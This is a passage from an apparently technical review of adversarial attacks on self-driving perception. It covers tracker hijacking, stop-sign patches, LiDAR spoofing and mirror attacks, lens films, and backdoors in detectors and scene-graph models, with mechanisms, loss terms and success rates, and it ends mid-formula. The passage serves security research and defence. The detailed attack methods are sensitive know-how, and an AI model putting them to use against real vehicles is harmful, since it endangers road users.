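Driving software can be much quicker to delete a track. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give R = 6 for Baidu Apollo and R = 5 for Autoware, two open-source driving systems. If the attack succeeds in each frame independently, the chance that it hides an object for R frames in a row is:

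| Share of frames in which the attack works | R = 5 | R = 6 | R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 90% | 89% | 30% |

These figures apply to one stretch of frames, and a longer approach gives the attacker more chances. The commercial cars that keep a stop sign in memory until they have passed it behave like trackers with a very large R.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate of over 98% to erase a tracked object, and that no earlier attack had come close to that rate. Both claims seem too strong. The 98% figure assumes R = 60, and they note that real systems usually have lower thresholds. Misses also tend to occur in consecutive frames, and in the 2018 *ShapeShifter* driving tests the detector almost never recognised the altered stop signs.

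### Moving a track

An attacker can also keep the track but send it the wrong way, which Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking. In the first altered frame, a patch makes the detector lose the real box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the prediction enough for the tracker to accept it, so the filter estimates that the object is moving sideways. In the following frames, the patch only has to hide the real box while the track drifts away.

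Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stays in the same place in the image, and the tracker accepts a match if the IoU is at least 0.3. The false box is 50 pixels to the left, which gives an IoU of 0.33. The filter moves its estimate 25 pixels to the left and infers a speed of 12.5 pixels per frame:

| Frame | What the attacker does | Predicted distance from the real car | IoU of prediction and real box |
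|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hides the real box and adds a false one | 0 pixels | 1.00 |
| 2 | Hides the real box | 37.5 pixels | 0.45 |
| 3 | Hides the real box | 50 pixels | 0.33 |
| 4 | Nothing | 62.5 pixels | 0.23 |

If the attacker stopped after one or two frames, the real box would match the track again, but after three frames it no longer does. The tracker then needs H frames to create a new track for the real car, and the old track can continue without a car for up to R frames.

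Jia and colleagues tested this digitally with the YOLOv3 detector on 20 clips, hand-picked from 100 random clips of a driving dataset. In ten clips they tried to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other ten they tried to make a car ahead appear to move out of the way. An attack counted as successful if the real car's box no longer matched any existing track once the attack stopped. Successful attacks took two to three altered frames on average. With three altered frames the success rate was nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the box. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's settings.

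The phantom car cutting in seems more dangerous than the real car that appears to move away. With the recommended thresholds, the phantom would last up to two seconds, long enough for a car to brake hard. The real car would be missing for only 0.2 seconds after the attack ends, in which time the car behind travels less than 3 metres at 30 mph. Jia and colleagues say a crash could follow, but the attacker would probably have to keep hiding the car for longer.

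A physical version would also be harder. In the tests, the attack tailored the patch to the individual frame and the current state of the track. A printed patch has the same pattern in every frame but would have to produce the right false box at the right moment. Jia and colleagues left physical patches to later work.

*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) reports that attacking a pedestrian tracker directly works better than existing attacks on the detector. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that tracking makes attacks on detection alone less effective.

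### Whether the car runs the stop sign

A track is still only an intermediate result in a driving system. Wang and colleagues asked whether hiding a stop sign from the detector changes what the whole vehicle does. They reproduced or obtained three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE, which a later study also tried on commercial cars), printed the signs and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often the detector found the sign in each range of distances.

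They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in a virtual San Francisco. The simulator supplied correct detections, and the researchers randomly deleted the same share of them as the real detector had missed at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a route planner from Apollo and standard controllers for speed and steering. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. The researchers tested five combinations of attack and detector, with ten runs of each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and recorded no violations.

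One of the attacks, RP2, added only about five percentage points to the rate at which YOLOv2 missed signs. YOLOv2 missed the altered sign in 71.2% of frames on average, but it also missed an unaltered sign in about 66% of frames over the same distances. Beyond 20 metres, it found neither altered nor ordinary signs. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

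The distance at which an attack works matters more than its average success rate. At 30 mph, the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop, so hiding the sign within that distance makes no difference. Under SIB, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

Wang and colleagues therefore optimised the attack pattern only for the range between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find an ordinary sign. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes. Earlier attacks sampled every size equally often, but when a car approaches at constant speed, the sign looks small in most frames. A sign that is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres is 50 wide at 20 metres, 100 at 10 metres and 200 at 5 metres. It grows by 25 pixels between 40 and 20 metres and by 100 between 10 and 5 metres, so equal sampling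 gives the shorter stretch four times the weight of the longer one, although the car spends only a quarter as many frames there. The corrected probability of a size s is proportional to 1/s².

The table compares the original and redesigned attacks. The critical range is the one in which detection can still affect whether the car stops.

| Attack and detector | Frames hidden in the critical range | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
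|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The dashes mark speeds that Wang and colleagues left out because the car did not always stop for an ordinary sign. The 10% at 25 mph required an extra smoothness term in the loss. A slower car is harder to fool because it can still stop when close to the sign, where the attacks are weakest.

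On average, the redesign raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. Changing the sizes alone raised it by 20 points and changing the range alone by 28, so the two changes work much better together. But the attacker needs full access to the detector, and all of the driving was simulated.

Wang and colleagues say that none of the representative earlier attacks had any effect on the whole system, but some of their other results qualify this. At 35 mph, when the car braked gently (at 3.4 m/s²), the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking thresholds and 50% with Autoware's. It caused none when the car braked at 6 m/s². Wang and colleagues do not report how often the gently braking car ran an ordinary sign, so the attack may not explain all of these violations.

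They also tested an earlier patterned T-shirt that hides pedestrians from detectors. They added the pattern digitally to videos of real people and fed the measured detection rates into the simulator. The original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. The reassuring result for stop signs therefore did not extend to people, even with the original pattern.

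The simulation may also underestimate hiding attacks, because it deleted detections independently in each frame. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, the probability of six independent misses in a row is only about 5%, but if the same number of misses were bunched together, the tracker could easily delete the track.

### From laser pulses to 3D boxes

A camera image does not contain distances, so many self-driving cars also use LiDAR. The sensor sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. Since the light travels to the object and back, the distance is

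d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo after 33 nanoseconds means an object about 5 metres away, and each further nanosecond adds 15 centimetres. By firing in many directions, the sensor builds up a point cloud, a list of points with three coordinates and a brightness each. Unlike pixels, these points have no fixed order, so attacks on images do not carry over directly, as Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, point out.

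*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how Apollo turned LiDAR points into 3D boxes. Apollo first removed points outside the road and sorted the rest into a 512 × 512 grid, seen from above. For each cell it calculated eight numbers, including the greatest height, average brightness and number of points. A neural network then estimated the probability that each cell belonged to an obstacle. Apollo joined neighbouring cells with a probability above 0.5 into clusters, discarded low-confidence clusters, and fitted a box around the points in each remaining cluster. A tracker linked these boxes over time.

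### False echoes, mirrors and unusual shapes

An attacker can create false points by sending laser pulses into a LiDAR sensor. The attacker uses a light detector to pick up the LiDAR's pulses and, after a chosen delay, sends a false echo with a laser. An echo that arrives 33 nanoseconds after the LiDAR sends a pulse appears as a point 5 metres away, even if the attacker's laser is farther away.

However, a few false points are not enough to make a network detect a car. Cao and colleagues' equipment could cover only 8 degrees horizontally, or about 70 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres, while a car 1.8 metres wide would cover about 20 degrees at that distance. They tried false walls and various other shapes and angles, but Apollo's network detected no obstacle in any of these tests.

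They then measured how precisely they could place points in a real sensor's data and modelled these limits mathematically. Using a white-box attack, they searched within those limits for arrangements of points that would make the network detect a false obstacle about 5 metres in front of the car. Following the gradient alone succeeded in only 30% of cases, because the search often got stuck in arrangements that no small change could improve. Starting the search from many different positions raised the rate to about 75%.

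Cao and colleagues used recorded driving data in Apollo's simulator to test how the car would react to the false obstacle. In one scenario the obstacle made a moving car brake suddenly, and in another it kept a car waiting at a junction after the light had changed. The experiments combine a real sensor with a simulated car, so they do not show whether someone could aim the laser accurately enough at a moving vehicle.

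*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) found a more general weakness in the detectors, which ignored occlusion. A real car blocks the laser, so the sensor receives few or no points from directly behind it, while a small group of false points blocks nothing. A black-box attack that used this weakness had a mean success rate of around 80% across the models tested. A defence called CARLO checks for occlusion and lowered the success rate to 5.5%. SVF, a detector that learns from the same information, lowered it to 2.3%.

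Occlusion is a good check because it depends on physics, but an attacker can imitate parts of it. *Invisible but Detected*, a short paper presented at USENIX, describes an attack with mirror sheets that reflect the laser away from the sensor. This leaves an empty patch in the point cloud that resembles the shadow behind an object, and the detector reports an object that is not there. In physical tests at 10 metres, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against the LiDAR detector PointPillars and 98% against another, SECOND-IoU. The paper also proposes a defence and reports that it was fully successful.

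Yahia, Alla and colleagues (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026) studied flat mirrors in front of a vehicle running Autoware. The mirrors can create a phantom obstacle through indirect reflection, or hide a real one by deflecting the sensor's beam. A 0.18-square-metre mirror costing less than $60 was enough to produce false detections, 74% of which the system classified as vehicles. The researchers traced the effect through planning and control to emergency braking.

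Attackers can also use specially shaped objects. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, explains that the surfaces of these objects change which pulses return to the sensor and from where, while the objects may look ordinary to people. Such an object can sit on or near a vehicle and disturb its point cloud. Unlike a laser spoofer, it needs no power, timing or aiming, but the attacker has to compute a shape that works from many directions.

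### When a second sensor helps

Much depends on how the car combines the sensors. Suppose an attack succeeds against the camera 60% of the time and against the LiDAR 30% of the time, independently. For two simple rules, the chances of fooling the car are:

| Rule | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Report an object if either sensor detects it | 18% | 72% |
| Report an object only if both detect it | 72% | 18% |

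If a car reacts to any object that at least one sensor detects, an attacker will find it harder to hide a pedestrian but easier to make the car brake for nothing. Requiring the sensors to agree has the opposite effect. Real systems often merge the data inside a neural network instead of using either rule, but designers still have to decide what the car should do when its sensors disagree.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In general,

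chance that both sensors fail = chance that the camera fails × chance that the LiDAR fails when the camera has failed

If a camera and a LiDAR each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If the LiDAR fails in 80% of the cases in which the camera does, both fail together 8% of the time, so adding the LiDAR helps very little. Using repeated frames from one camera or a vote over several views also helps very little when the failures usually coincide.

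LiDAR should be a good safeguard against a patterned T-shirt, because ink does not change the shape of the body. It is less useful for a stop sign, whose meaning depends on colour and lettering as well as shape. Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections of pedestrians against LiDAR, but add that this is not a fundamental defence, citing *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), a study of attacks on both sensors together. An object's shape affects both its camera image and its laser echoes, so an attacker can optimise one shape to fool both sensors. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) counts 3D-printed objects made to defeat camera-LiDAR fusion among the established types of attack.

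Adding a third sensor does not necessarily prevent a detector from being fooled. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the abstract of a study in which researchers attacked LiDAR, camera and radar with a single type of object. On a real vehicle testbed, two small objects of this type were enough to hide a target vehicle continuously.

An attacker can sometimes fool a system with two sensors by attacking only one, if the false data fits what the other detects. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier LiDAR spoofing attacks did not disrupt systems that also used a camera, and introduced the frustum attack. A box in a camera image gives a car's direction but not its distance, so the car could be anywhere in a region that widens away from the camera,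 called a frustum. If an attacker places false LiDAR points in a real car's frustum, both sensors detect a car in that direction, but the LiDAR gives the wrong distance. Sustaining the attack over time also misled the tracker and affected the autonomous vehicle's control. Tracking offers little protection here because the false positions change smoothly from frame to frame.

### Attacks on the sensor itself

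Tracking also helps little when the fault lies in front of the lens, because every frame contains the same error. In the perspective-shift attack, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich covered a sensor with a film that bends light by a fixed angle, which shifts the sensor's view. The film works on both cameras and LiDAR. With a shift of 20 degrees, an object 20 metres away would appear about 7 metres to the side, roughly two traffic lanes. Their paper won the best-paper award at VehicleSec in August 2026, according to USENIX.

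The researchers tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a real research vehicle. It changed the detected positions of objects but had only a minor effect on the object detectors' confidence, so a car that monitors only confidence would be unlikely to detect the attack. The film had much greater effects on lane detection and on the car's estimate of its own movement. Calipari and colleagues say these errors could lead a car into the opposite lane.

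One suggested defence is to look for physical traces of film on the sensors and for contradictions in the scene. Comparing sensors should also reveal film that is on only one of them, since a camera and a LiDAR would disagree about where everything is. If both have the same film, their errors may match. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker needs physical contact with the car. However, the sensors are on the outside, and few drivers check them for tape.

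*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* describes an attack in which someone makes a small scratch on a camera's front optical element while the car is unattended. This attack also doesn't require the attacker to be present afterward, because the scratch stays on the camera. A second camera behind different glass would protect against this better than any number of extra frames from the damaged one.

Information from other cars could help against all of these attacks on single vehicles. Duke University's *WARNING*, an account of the frustum study, notes that an attacker is unlikely to hit every car at once. A neighbouring car with unaffected sensors and a different angle of view would probably still detect the pedestrian. But the cars then have to trust each other's messages. *From Threat to Trust*, by Wang, Muller and colleagues, presents an attack called SOMBRA that hides objects from a car by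 inserting fabricated data into the shared messages, without touching the sensors.

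## Attacks on scene graphs made from a single image

A scene-graph model that starts from a detector's boxes inherits the detector's errors. It can also get relations wrong when every box and label is right, so an attacker can target the relations separately. The models covered here build a new graph for each image, unlike those that tie a graph to a 3D map. Researchers have studied attacks on these single-image models far less than attacks on detectors. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, one on altering the images given to a trained model and the other on planting a backdoor during training.

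### From boxes to ranked relations

After the detector returns its boxes, a scene-graph model forms ordered pairs of the objects, because "pedestrian in front of car" and "car in front of pedestrian" mean different things. With n objects, there are n(n − 1) such pairs.

*Robo-SGG* (Lv, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical model scores each pair of objects. The model combines the features of the subject, the object and the "union box", the smallest box that contains both, then computes a score for every predicate in its vocabulary. The union box often includes background, so an attacker may be able to change a relation without altering the pixels of either object.

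Finally, the model ranks the triplets from all pairs in one list. For the pedestrian, the car and the stop sign at the junction, the list might look like this, with only the best predicate for each pair:

| Rank | Triplet | Score | Recorded by the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian – in front of – car | 0.80 | Yes |
| 2 | car – behind – pedestrian | 0.70 | Yes |
| 3 | stop sign – near – car | 0.60 | Yes |
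| 4 | pedestrian – near – stop sign | 0.50 | No |
| 5 | car – near – stop sign | 0.40 | No |
| 6 | stop sign – near – pedestrian | 0.30 | Yes |

The usual measure is Recall@K, the share of the recorded triplets that appear among the model's K best, averaged over images:

Recall@K = (recorded triplets among the top K) / (all recorded triplets)

In the example, Recall@3 is 3/4, or 0.75. The measure ignores precision because annotators record only some of the true relations. The car is near the stop sign, so it would be unfair to count that triplet as an error. In practice K is usually 20, 50 or 100.

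A few predicates, such as "on" and "has", make up most of the annotations, so a model can score well by learning little else. Many papers therefore report mean recall, which averages recall across predicates so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

The results also depend on what the model receives. *Towards Unbiased and Robust Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Generation and Anticipation* (2024) lists three standard modes, which researchers use for both video and single images:

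| Mode | Input | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate classification (PredCls) | Image, boxes and labels | Predicates |
| Scene graph classification (SGCls) | Image and boxes | Labels and predicates |
| Scene graph detection (SGDet) | Image only | Boxes, labels and predicates |

Only SGDet resembles real use. A hiding attack cannot even occur in the other two modes, because the test supplies the boxes.

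### Lost objects and false relations

Suppose an attack hides the pedestrian. According to the 2021 survey by Chang and colleagues, a scene-graph model automatically removes an edge when it classifies one of the objects as background. Four of the six pairs in the example include the pedestrian, so only the two between the car and the stop sign remain, and Recall@3 falls from 0.75 to 0.25. In general, losing one of n objects removes 2(n − 1) of the n(n − 1) pairs, or 2/n of them, which is two thirds in a scene with three objects and a fifth in a scene with ten.

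If the attacker leaves all three objects alone and raises the score of "pedestrian – behind – car" from 0.10 to 0.85, the false triplet moves to the top of the list. If the model allows only one predicate per pair, the false predicate replaces the correct one and Recall@3 falls to 0.5. Object-detection mAP would not change, since every box and label is still correct.

The graph now has the pedestrian behind the car and the car behind the pedestrian. A consistency check could catch the contradiction, but an attacker who also changed the second triplet to "car – in front of – pedestrian" would make the graph consistent but still false. Recall@3 would then be 0.25, the same as when the pedestrian vanished, although the two graphs are wrong in different ways.

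An attacker can also target the ranking. If altered pixels raise the table's three lowest scores above 0.80, those triplets displace the top three, whose own scores stay the same. Recall@3 falls to 0.25 even though none of the model's triplets is false.

### Steering the graph at test time

Zhao and colleagues (2024) attacked trained models in *Adversarial Attacks on Scene Graph Generation* (IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security). The attacker chooses a set of triplets and alters the image so that the predicted graph moves towards them. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 2021 survey, cite the paper as recent work on test-time attacks in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, and describe security studies in this field as limited.

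Zhao and colleagues attacked models in two modes, SGDet and SGCls. SGCls raises a problem that does not arise for image classifiers. An attacker can take the target graph from another photograph, such as one of a dog on a sofa next to a lamp. But SGCls uses fixed boxes from the image under attack. If none of them matches the dog's box in the target, the model cannot produce that graph, however the pixels change. Zhao and colleagues solved this by assigning the target's labels to boxes in the attacked image, which gives a graph the model could in principle return.

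The other difficulty is the number of predictions. A detector that reports 30 objects creates 870 ordered pairs, while the attacker may care about only five. If the loss covers all of them, most of the gradient comes from pairs irrelevant to the goal, and some of those gradients work against it. The two-step weighted attack removes the predicted objects and triplets that interfere with the target and optimizes the pixel changes for the rest. Dense Adversary Generation, the detector attack by Xie and colleagues, similarly ignored proposals that the detector already misclassified.

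Zhao and colleagues report that the weighting raised the success rate considerably in both modes. The SGDet result is more relevant to real systems, because the attack must keep the necessary boxes in place while changing what the model predicts about them. In SGCls the boxes are fixed, so the attack cannot fail by moving or removing them. In both modes, the attack digitally alters an image file.

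### Backdoors in detectors

A backdoor in a detector is easier to understand than one in a scene-graph model, because the trigger normally sits on the object whose detection it changes. *BadDet+* covers two kinds of backdoor attack. In a disappearance attack, the detector misses any object that carries the trigger (a small blue square). In a misclassification attack, the detector gives an object with the trigger a label the attacker chose.

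Earlier backdoor attacks mostly changed only the training data, for example by deleting the boxes of marked objects. *BadDet+* also changes the training loss. For every predicted box that strongly overlaps a marked object, it adds the penalty

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

where z is the model's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If z is 2 above the threshold, the penalty is about 2.13, and if it is 2 below, about 0.13. Training therefore pushes the true label's score down whenever the trigger is present. (For Faster R-CNN, the penalty uses the score relative to those of the other classes.)

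On the COCO dataset, a Faster R-CNN trained this way missed 98.5% of marked objects, while its mAP on clean images fell only from 37.0 to 36.1. In the misclassification attack, an older method, BadDet, made the detector report the false label for 99.5% of marked objects, but the detector still reported the true label for 44.7% of them, since it can return two boxes for one object. With the penalty, *BadDet+* had the same success rate and reduced the share of marked objects still given their true label to 3.2%.

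The backdoors were weaker with physical triggers. For Faster R-CNN models trained on traffic signs, the disappearance rate averaged 94.9% with digital triggers and 62.0% in a set of images with physical ones. Further training on 50 or 100 clean images did not reliably remove the backdoor. In most cases, more than 40% of marked objects still disappeared.

These results assume that the attacker controls the training and, in the main tests, marks objects in half of the images. This would be hard for someone who can only add pictures to a public dataset, but not for someone who trains a model and offers it for download.

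### A backdoor that changes only relations

Chang and colleagues also assume that the attacker publishes a trained scene-graph model that others build into their own systems. They describe their work, due to appear at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026, as the first study of backdoors in scene graph generation.

In the main experiment, the attacker wants the model to predict "in front of" for every annotated pair whose object is a car, but only when a 32 × 32 pixel green square appears near the bottom-left corner of the image. This trigger should change "pedestrian – behind – car" to "pedestrian – in front of – car" and leave "pedestrian – near – stop sign" unchanged. The trigger stays in the corner because the attacker does not know where the cars will be.

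The researchers used Visual Genome, a dataset of about 108,000 photographs, with 150 kinds of object and 50 predicates. They took the 530 training images (0.7% of the set) that had at least one suitable pair, added the square and changed the predicates, but left the boxes and object labels correct. They then fine-tuned clean models with two additional loss terms.

One term pushes the false triplets up the ranking:

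L_rank = max(0, m − z⁺ + z⁻)

Here z⁺ is the average score of "in front of" over the car pairs, z⁻ is the average score of the 20 strongest competing pairs, and m is a margin. With m = 3, z⁺ = 2 and z⁻ = 4, the loss is 5. If z⁻ stays at 4, the loss reaches zero when z⁺ reaches 7.

The other term teaches the model to react only to the trigger:

L_contrast = −log[ A / (A + B) ]

A is the sum of exp(g/0.07) over car pairs in images with the square, where g is the pair's score for "in front of". B is the same sum over car pairs in clean images and other pairs in images with the square. With one pair in each sum, scoring 0.50 in A and 0.43 in B, the loss is 0.31. If the score in B falls to 0.29, the loss falls to 0.05.

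They tested two designs in SGDet mode. OvSGTR combines image and text processing, and they trained it both as an open-vocabulary model, which can use predicates absent from its training data, and as a closed-set model with a fixed list. RelationFormer uses images only. All figures are percentages at K = 100:

| Model | Training | Recall on clean images | False relation, with trigger | False relation, without trigger |
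|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, open-vocabulary | Clean | 19.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Altered images only | 16.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | Full attack | 18.8 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| OvSGTR, closed-set | Clean | 39.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Altered images only | 34.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| | Full attack | 37.1 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| RelationFormer | Clean | 29.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | Altered images only | 25.0 | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| | Full attack | 27.9 | 48.5 | 4.7 |

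The success rate is the share of car pairs for which the false triplet appears among the model's top 100. The 59.0% rate is lower than the 98% for detectors, but this attack can succeed only if the model also finds both objects and ranks the triplet high enough. On clean images, the clean open-vocabulary model placed the true relation in its top 100 for only 7.1% of the car pairs, so the backdoored model reported the false relation much more reliably than the clean model reported the true one. When only the top 20 triplets were counted (K = 20), the attack's success rate fell to 27.1%.

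The altered images alone did not plant a usable backdoor. They made the two closed-set models predict "in front of" more often for cars in general, and the trigger made almost no difference. The results on clean images show that the 21.4% for RelationFormer reflects this general shift rather than a partly successful attack. The ranking term alone had a similar side effect on the open-vocabulary model. It raised the success rate to 53.6% but also produced the false relation in 14.5% of cases without the trigger. Only the contrast term reduced that rate to zero.

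*BadDet+* also found that altering the data alone was unreliable, though it worked well on some detectors. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who trains their own scene-graph model on public data, but not for someone who downloads a finished model. That person could test recall on clean images, but a fall from 19.1 to 18.8 would hardly raise suspicion. The loss was somewhat larger for predicates absent from training, from 13.9 to 12.8. Even the closed-set model's drop of 2.3 points could pass for ordinary variation between training runs.

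The attack does not depend on the exact patch. Squares of 16 and 64 pixels worked as well as the original on the open-vocabulary model. A black square, a faint text watermark and a square in a random corner succeeded 50% to 55% of the time, after subtracting false activations. An unlikely target relation, "lying on", worked about as well as "in front of". In one example, the backdoor also affected a bus, although the attack had targeted only cars.

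All of these triggers are digital. A physical attacker would have to keep the patch in a corner of the camera's view, perhaps by sticking it to the lens cover. The drop in effectiveness that *BadDet+* recorded with physical triggers suggests that success rates would be lower, but nobody appears to have tried a physical attack on a scene-graph model.

### How a square in the corner reaches the cars

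It is not obvious why the attack works. The features of a pedestrian and a car come mostly from their own parts of the image, and the green square may be far from both. Chang and colleagues suspected a component that many recent models have added to improve accuracy. Besides the features of the subject (h_s) and the object (h_o), these models compute a global context feature (h_r) from the whole image and use all three to predict the relation:

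r = h_s ‖ h_o ‖ h_r

where ‖ means that the model combines the parts. To test the idea, the researchers gave the backdoored model an image with the square but replaced h_r with the value from the same image without it. Everything else still came from the image with the square.

As a simplified example, suppose the model adds up separate contributions to each score, and "behind" scores 2.0 for the pedestrian and the car. "In front of" gets 0.5 from the features of the two objects and 3.0 from the global feature, so the model predicts it with a score of 3.5. If swapping in the clean global feature reduces that contribution to 0.2, "in front of" falls to 0.7 and the model predicts "behind" instead. If the square had acted mainly through the objects' own features, the swap would have left most of the 3.5 in place.

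The swap lowered attack success (after subtracting false activations) from 59.0 to 0 in the open-vocabulary model, from 43.3 to 0 in the closed-set version and from 43.8 to 1.0 in RelationFormer. Recall for the other relations stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the swap had not simply broken the models. When the researchers blended the two versions of h_r, attack success fell steadily as the share of the clean version grew. In the backdoored OvSGTR, 7.7% of global attention went to the area of the square, compared with 0.17% in the clean model.

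This is strong evidence that the finished backdoors need the global feature, but weaker evidence that a model without one would be safe. Chang and colleagues also swapped the feature during training, so that the model could not learn the trigger through it. The attack on open-vocabulary OvSGTR then failed almost completely, and recall fell considerably. On closed-set OvSGTR, recall also fell, but the attack's success rate remained high. RelationFormer kept both its backdoor and its accuracy, so at least that model can learn the trigger another way when the easiest way is blocked.

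The swap cannot serve as a defence either, because it requires the same image without the trigger, and a defender who had that image could give it to the model directly. With only the triggered image, the defender would have to estimate the clean feature, which means first finding or removing a patch of unknown shape and position. Deleting the global feature would be easier, but it would discard information that these models use for ordinary predictions.

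### Fog, noise and an adversary

Researchers have paid more attention to natural damage than to deliberate attacks. *HiKER-SGG* (Zhang, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test set built from Visual Genome with 20 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, sun glare and wildfire smoke. Its model first chooses a broad group of predicates and then narrows the choice, multiplying the probabilities at each level, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a final probability of about 0.50. The idea is that a blurred image may still show that a relation is spatial when the exact predicate is hard to make out.

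The model was trained only on clean images. In PredCls mode, with one predicate per object pair, its mean recall at K = 20 fell from 33.4 on clean images to an average of 26.8 on corrupted ones, a relative drop of 19.8%. For two earlier models, the drops were 23.7% and 25.5%.

An average over 20 corruptions is a sensible summary for a camera that faces varied weather, but an attacker would choose the most damaging one. Glass blur, the worst of the 20, lowered recall to 22.4, a drop of about a third. An optimised attack, which isn't limited to a fixed list, could do more harm. It might also exploit the hierarchy, because an early error in choosing the broad group rules out every correct predicate. Since PredCls supplies correct boxes and labels, the figures also leave out all the damage an attacker could do through the detector.

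*Robo-SGG* improves on these results by relying more on the layout of the boxes. When Lv and colleagues added their method to the best existing model, mean recall at K = 50 on the corrupted images rose by 5.6% to 8.0% in relative terms, depending on the mode. They assume that corruption leaves the layout unchanged. This is reasonable for fog, at least when the test supplies the boxes, but attacks such as RAP are designed to move boxes. Relying more on layout could therefore make a model do worse under such attacks. Nobody has shown this, and the paper mentions adversarial images only as another type of impaired input.

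Beyond the two main studies, there is little adversarial work on relations, and most of it is indirect. *Boosting Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Patches with Visual Relations* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a scene graph to design patches that disrupt relations and are meant to fool models for several visual reasoning tasks. Yin and colleagues use relations between objects to detect attacks on ordinary detectors.

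*DINOgraph* (Ben Ayed, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, uses a language model to check scene graphs for contradictions after a simulated attack. Ben Ayed simulated the attack by changing one object's label directly, without altering any pixels. The model detected clear contradictions but also raised false alarms and missed some errors, and Ben Ayed calls the work a proof of concept. An attacker who optimised the image could look for a false graph that contains no contradiction.

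## How 3D scene graphs are built and how false detections enter them

A 3D scene graph merges many images into one lasting record. Merging can remove a false label if enough other images produce the correct one, but a false label that survives merging stays in the record.

According to Rotondi and colleagues, most systems create object nodes in a similar way. A detector or segmentation model outlines the objects in each colour image. The system then uses depth data and the camera's position to place the outlined pixels in 3D, and merges the results from different viewpoints. The merging rule largely determines which false detections enter the graph, and three well-known systems use quite different rules.

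### Voting over panoramas

Armeni and colleagues start from a finished scan of a building, with a 3D mesh (a surface made of small flat faces), a set of panoramic photographs and the position of each camera. They detect and outline objects with Mask R-CNN. Detectors often fail on objects cut off at the edge of an image, so the program takes 225 overlapping views from each panorama by turning a virtual camera in 15-degree steps at three tilts and three zoom levels. At least one view should then show each object whole and near the middle. The program keeps only detections with a confidence of at least 0.7.

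The detections then vote on every pixel i of the panorama. The weight of a class λ is

w(i, λ) = Σ S_d / ‖C_d − C_v‖

where the sum covers all detections d of that class that include the pixel. S_d is the detection's confidence, C_d is its centre, and C_v is the centre of the view. A confident detection near the middle of its view therefore counts most.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a chair has a patterned cushion, and three views produce detections that cover the same pixel:

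| Label | Confidence | Distance from the view's centre | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.9 | 300 pixels | 0.0030 |
| Chair | 0.9 | 200 pixels | 0.0045 |
| Suitcase | 0.8 | 80 pixels | 0.0100 |

At that pixel, "chair" totals 0.0075 and "suitcase" totals 0.0100, so one false detection outweighs two correct ones. Each detection then takes the most common label among its pixels, so the false detection may not relabel the whole chair. If it covers only 30% of the chair, "chair" is still the label on the other 70%, and the two correct detections keep their label.

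With more views, one false detection rarely wins. By a rough count from the angles and zoom levels, an object at eye level appears in about 50 of the 225 views. If 49 of them contribute correct detections like the one at 200 pixels, "chair" has a weight of about 0.22. The false detection would have to lie within 4 pixels of its view's centre to beat that. (The published formula sets no minimum distance, so a detection almost exactly at the centre could outweigh all the rest.)

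However, all 50 views come from the same photograph, so they differ in framing but show the cushion in the same light and from the same angle. A pattern that fools the detector in one view will probably fool it in many of the others, and this vote offers little protection against that.

Comparing panoramas taken from different places should help more. The program projects the labels from each panorama onto the mesh, and the panoramas vote on each face. If d_k is the distance from camera k to the face, then camera j has the weight

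w_j = (Σ d_k) / d_j

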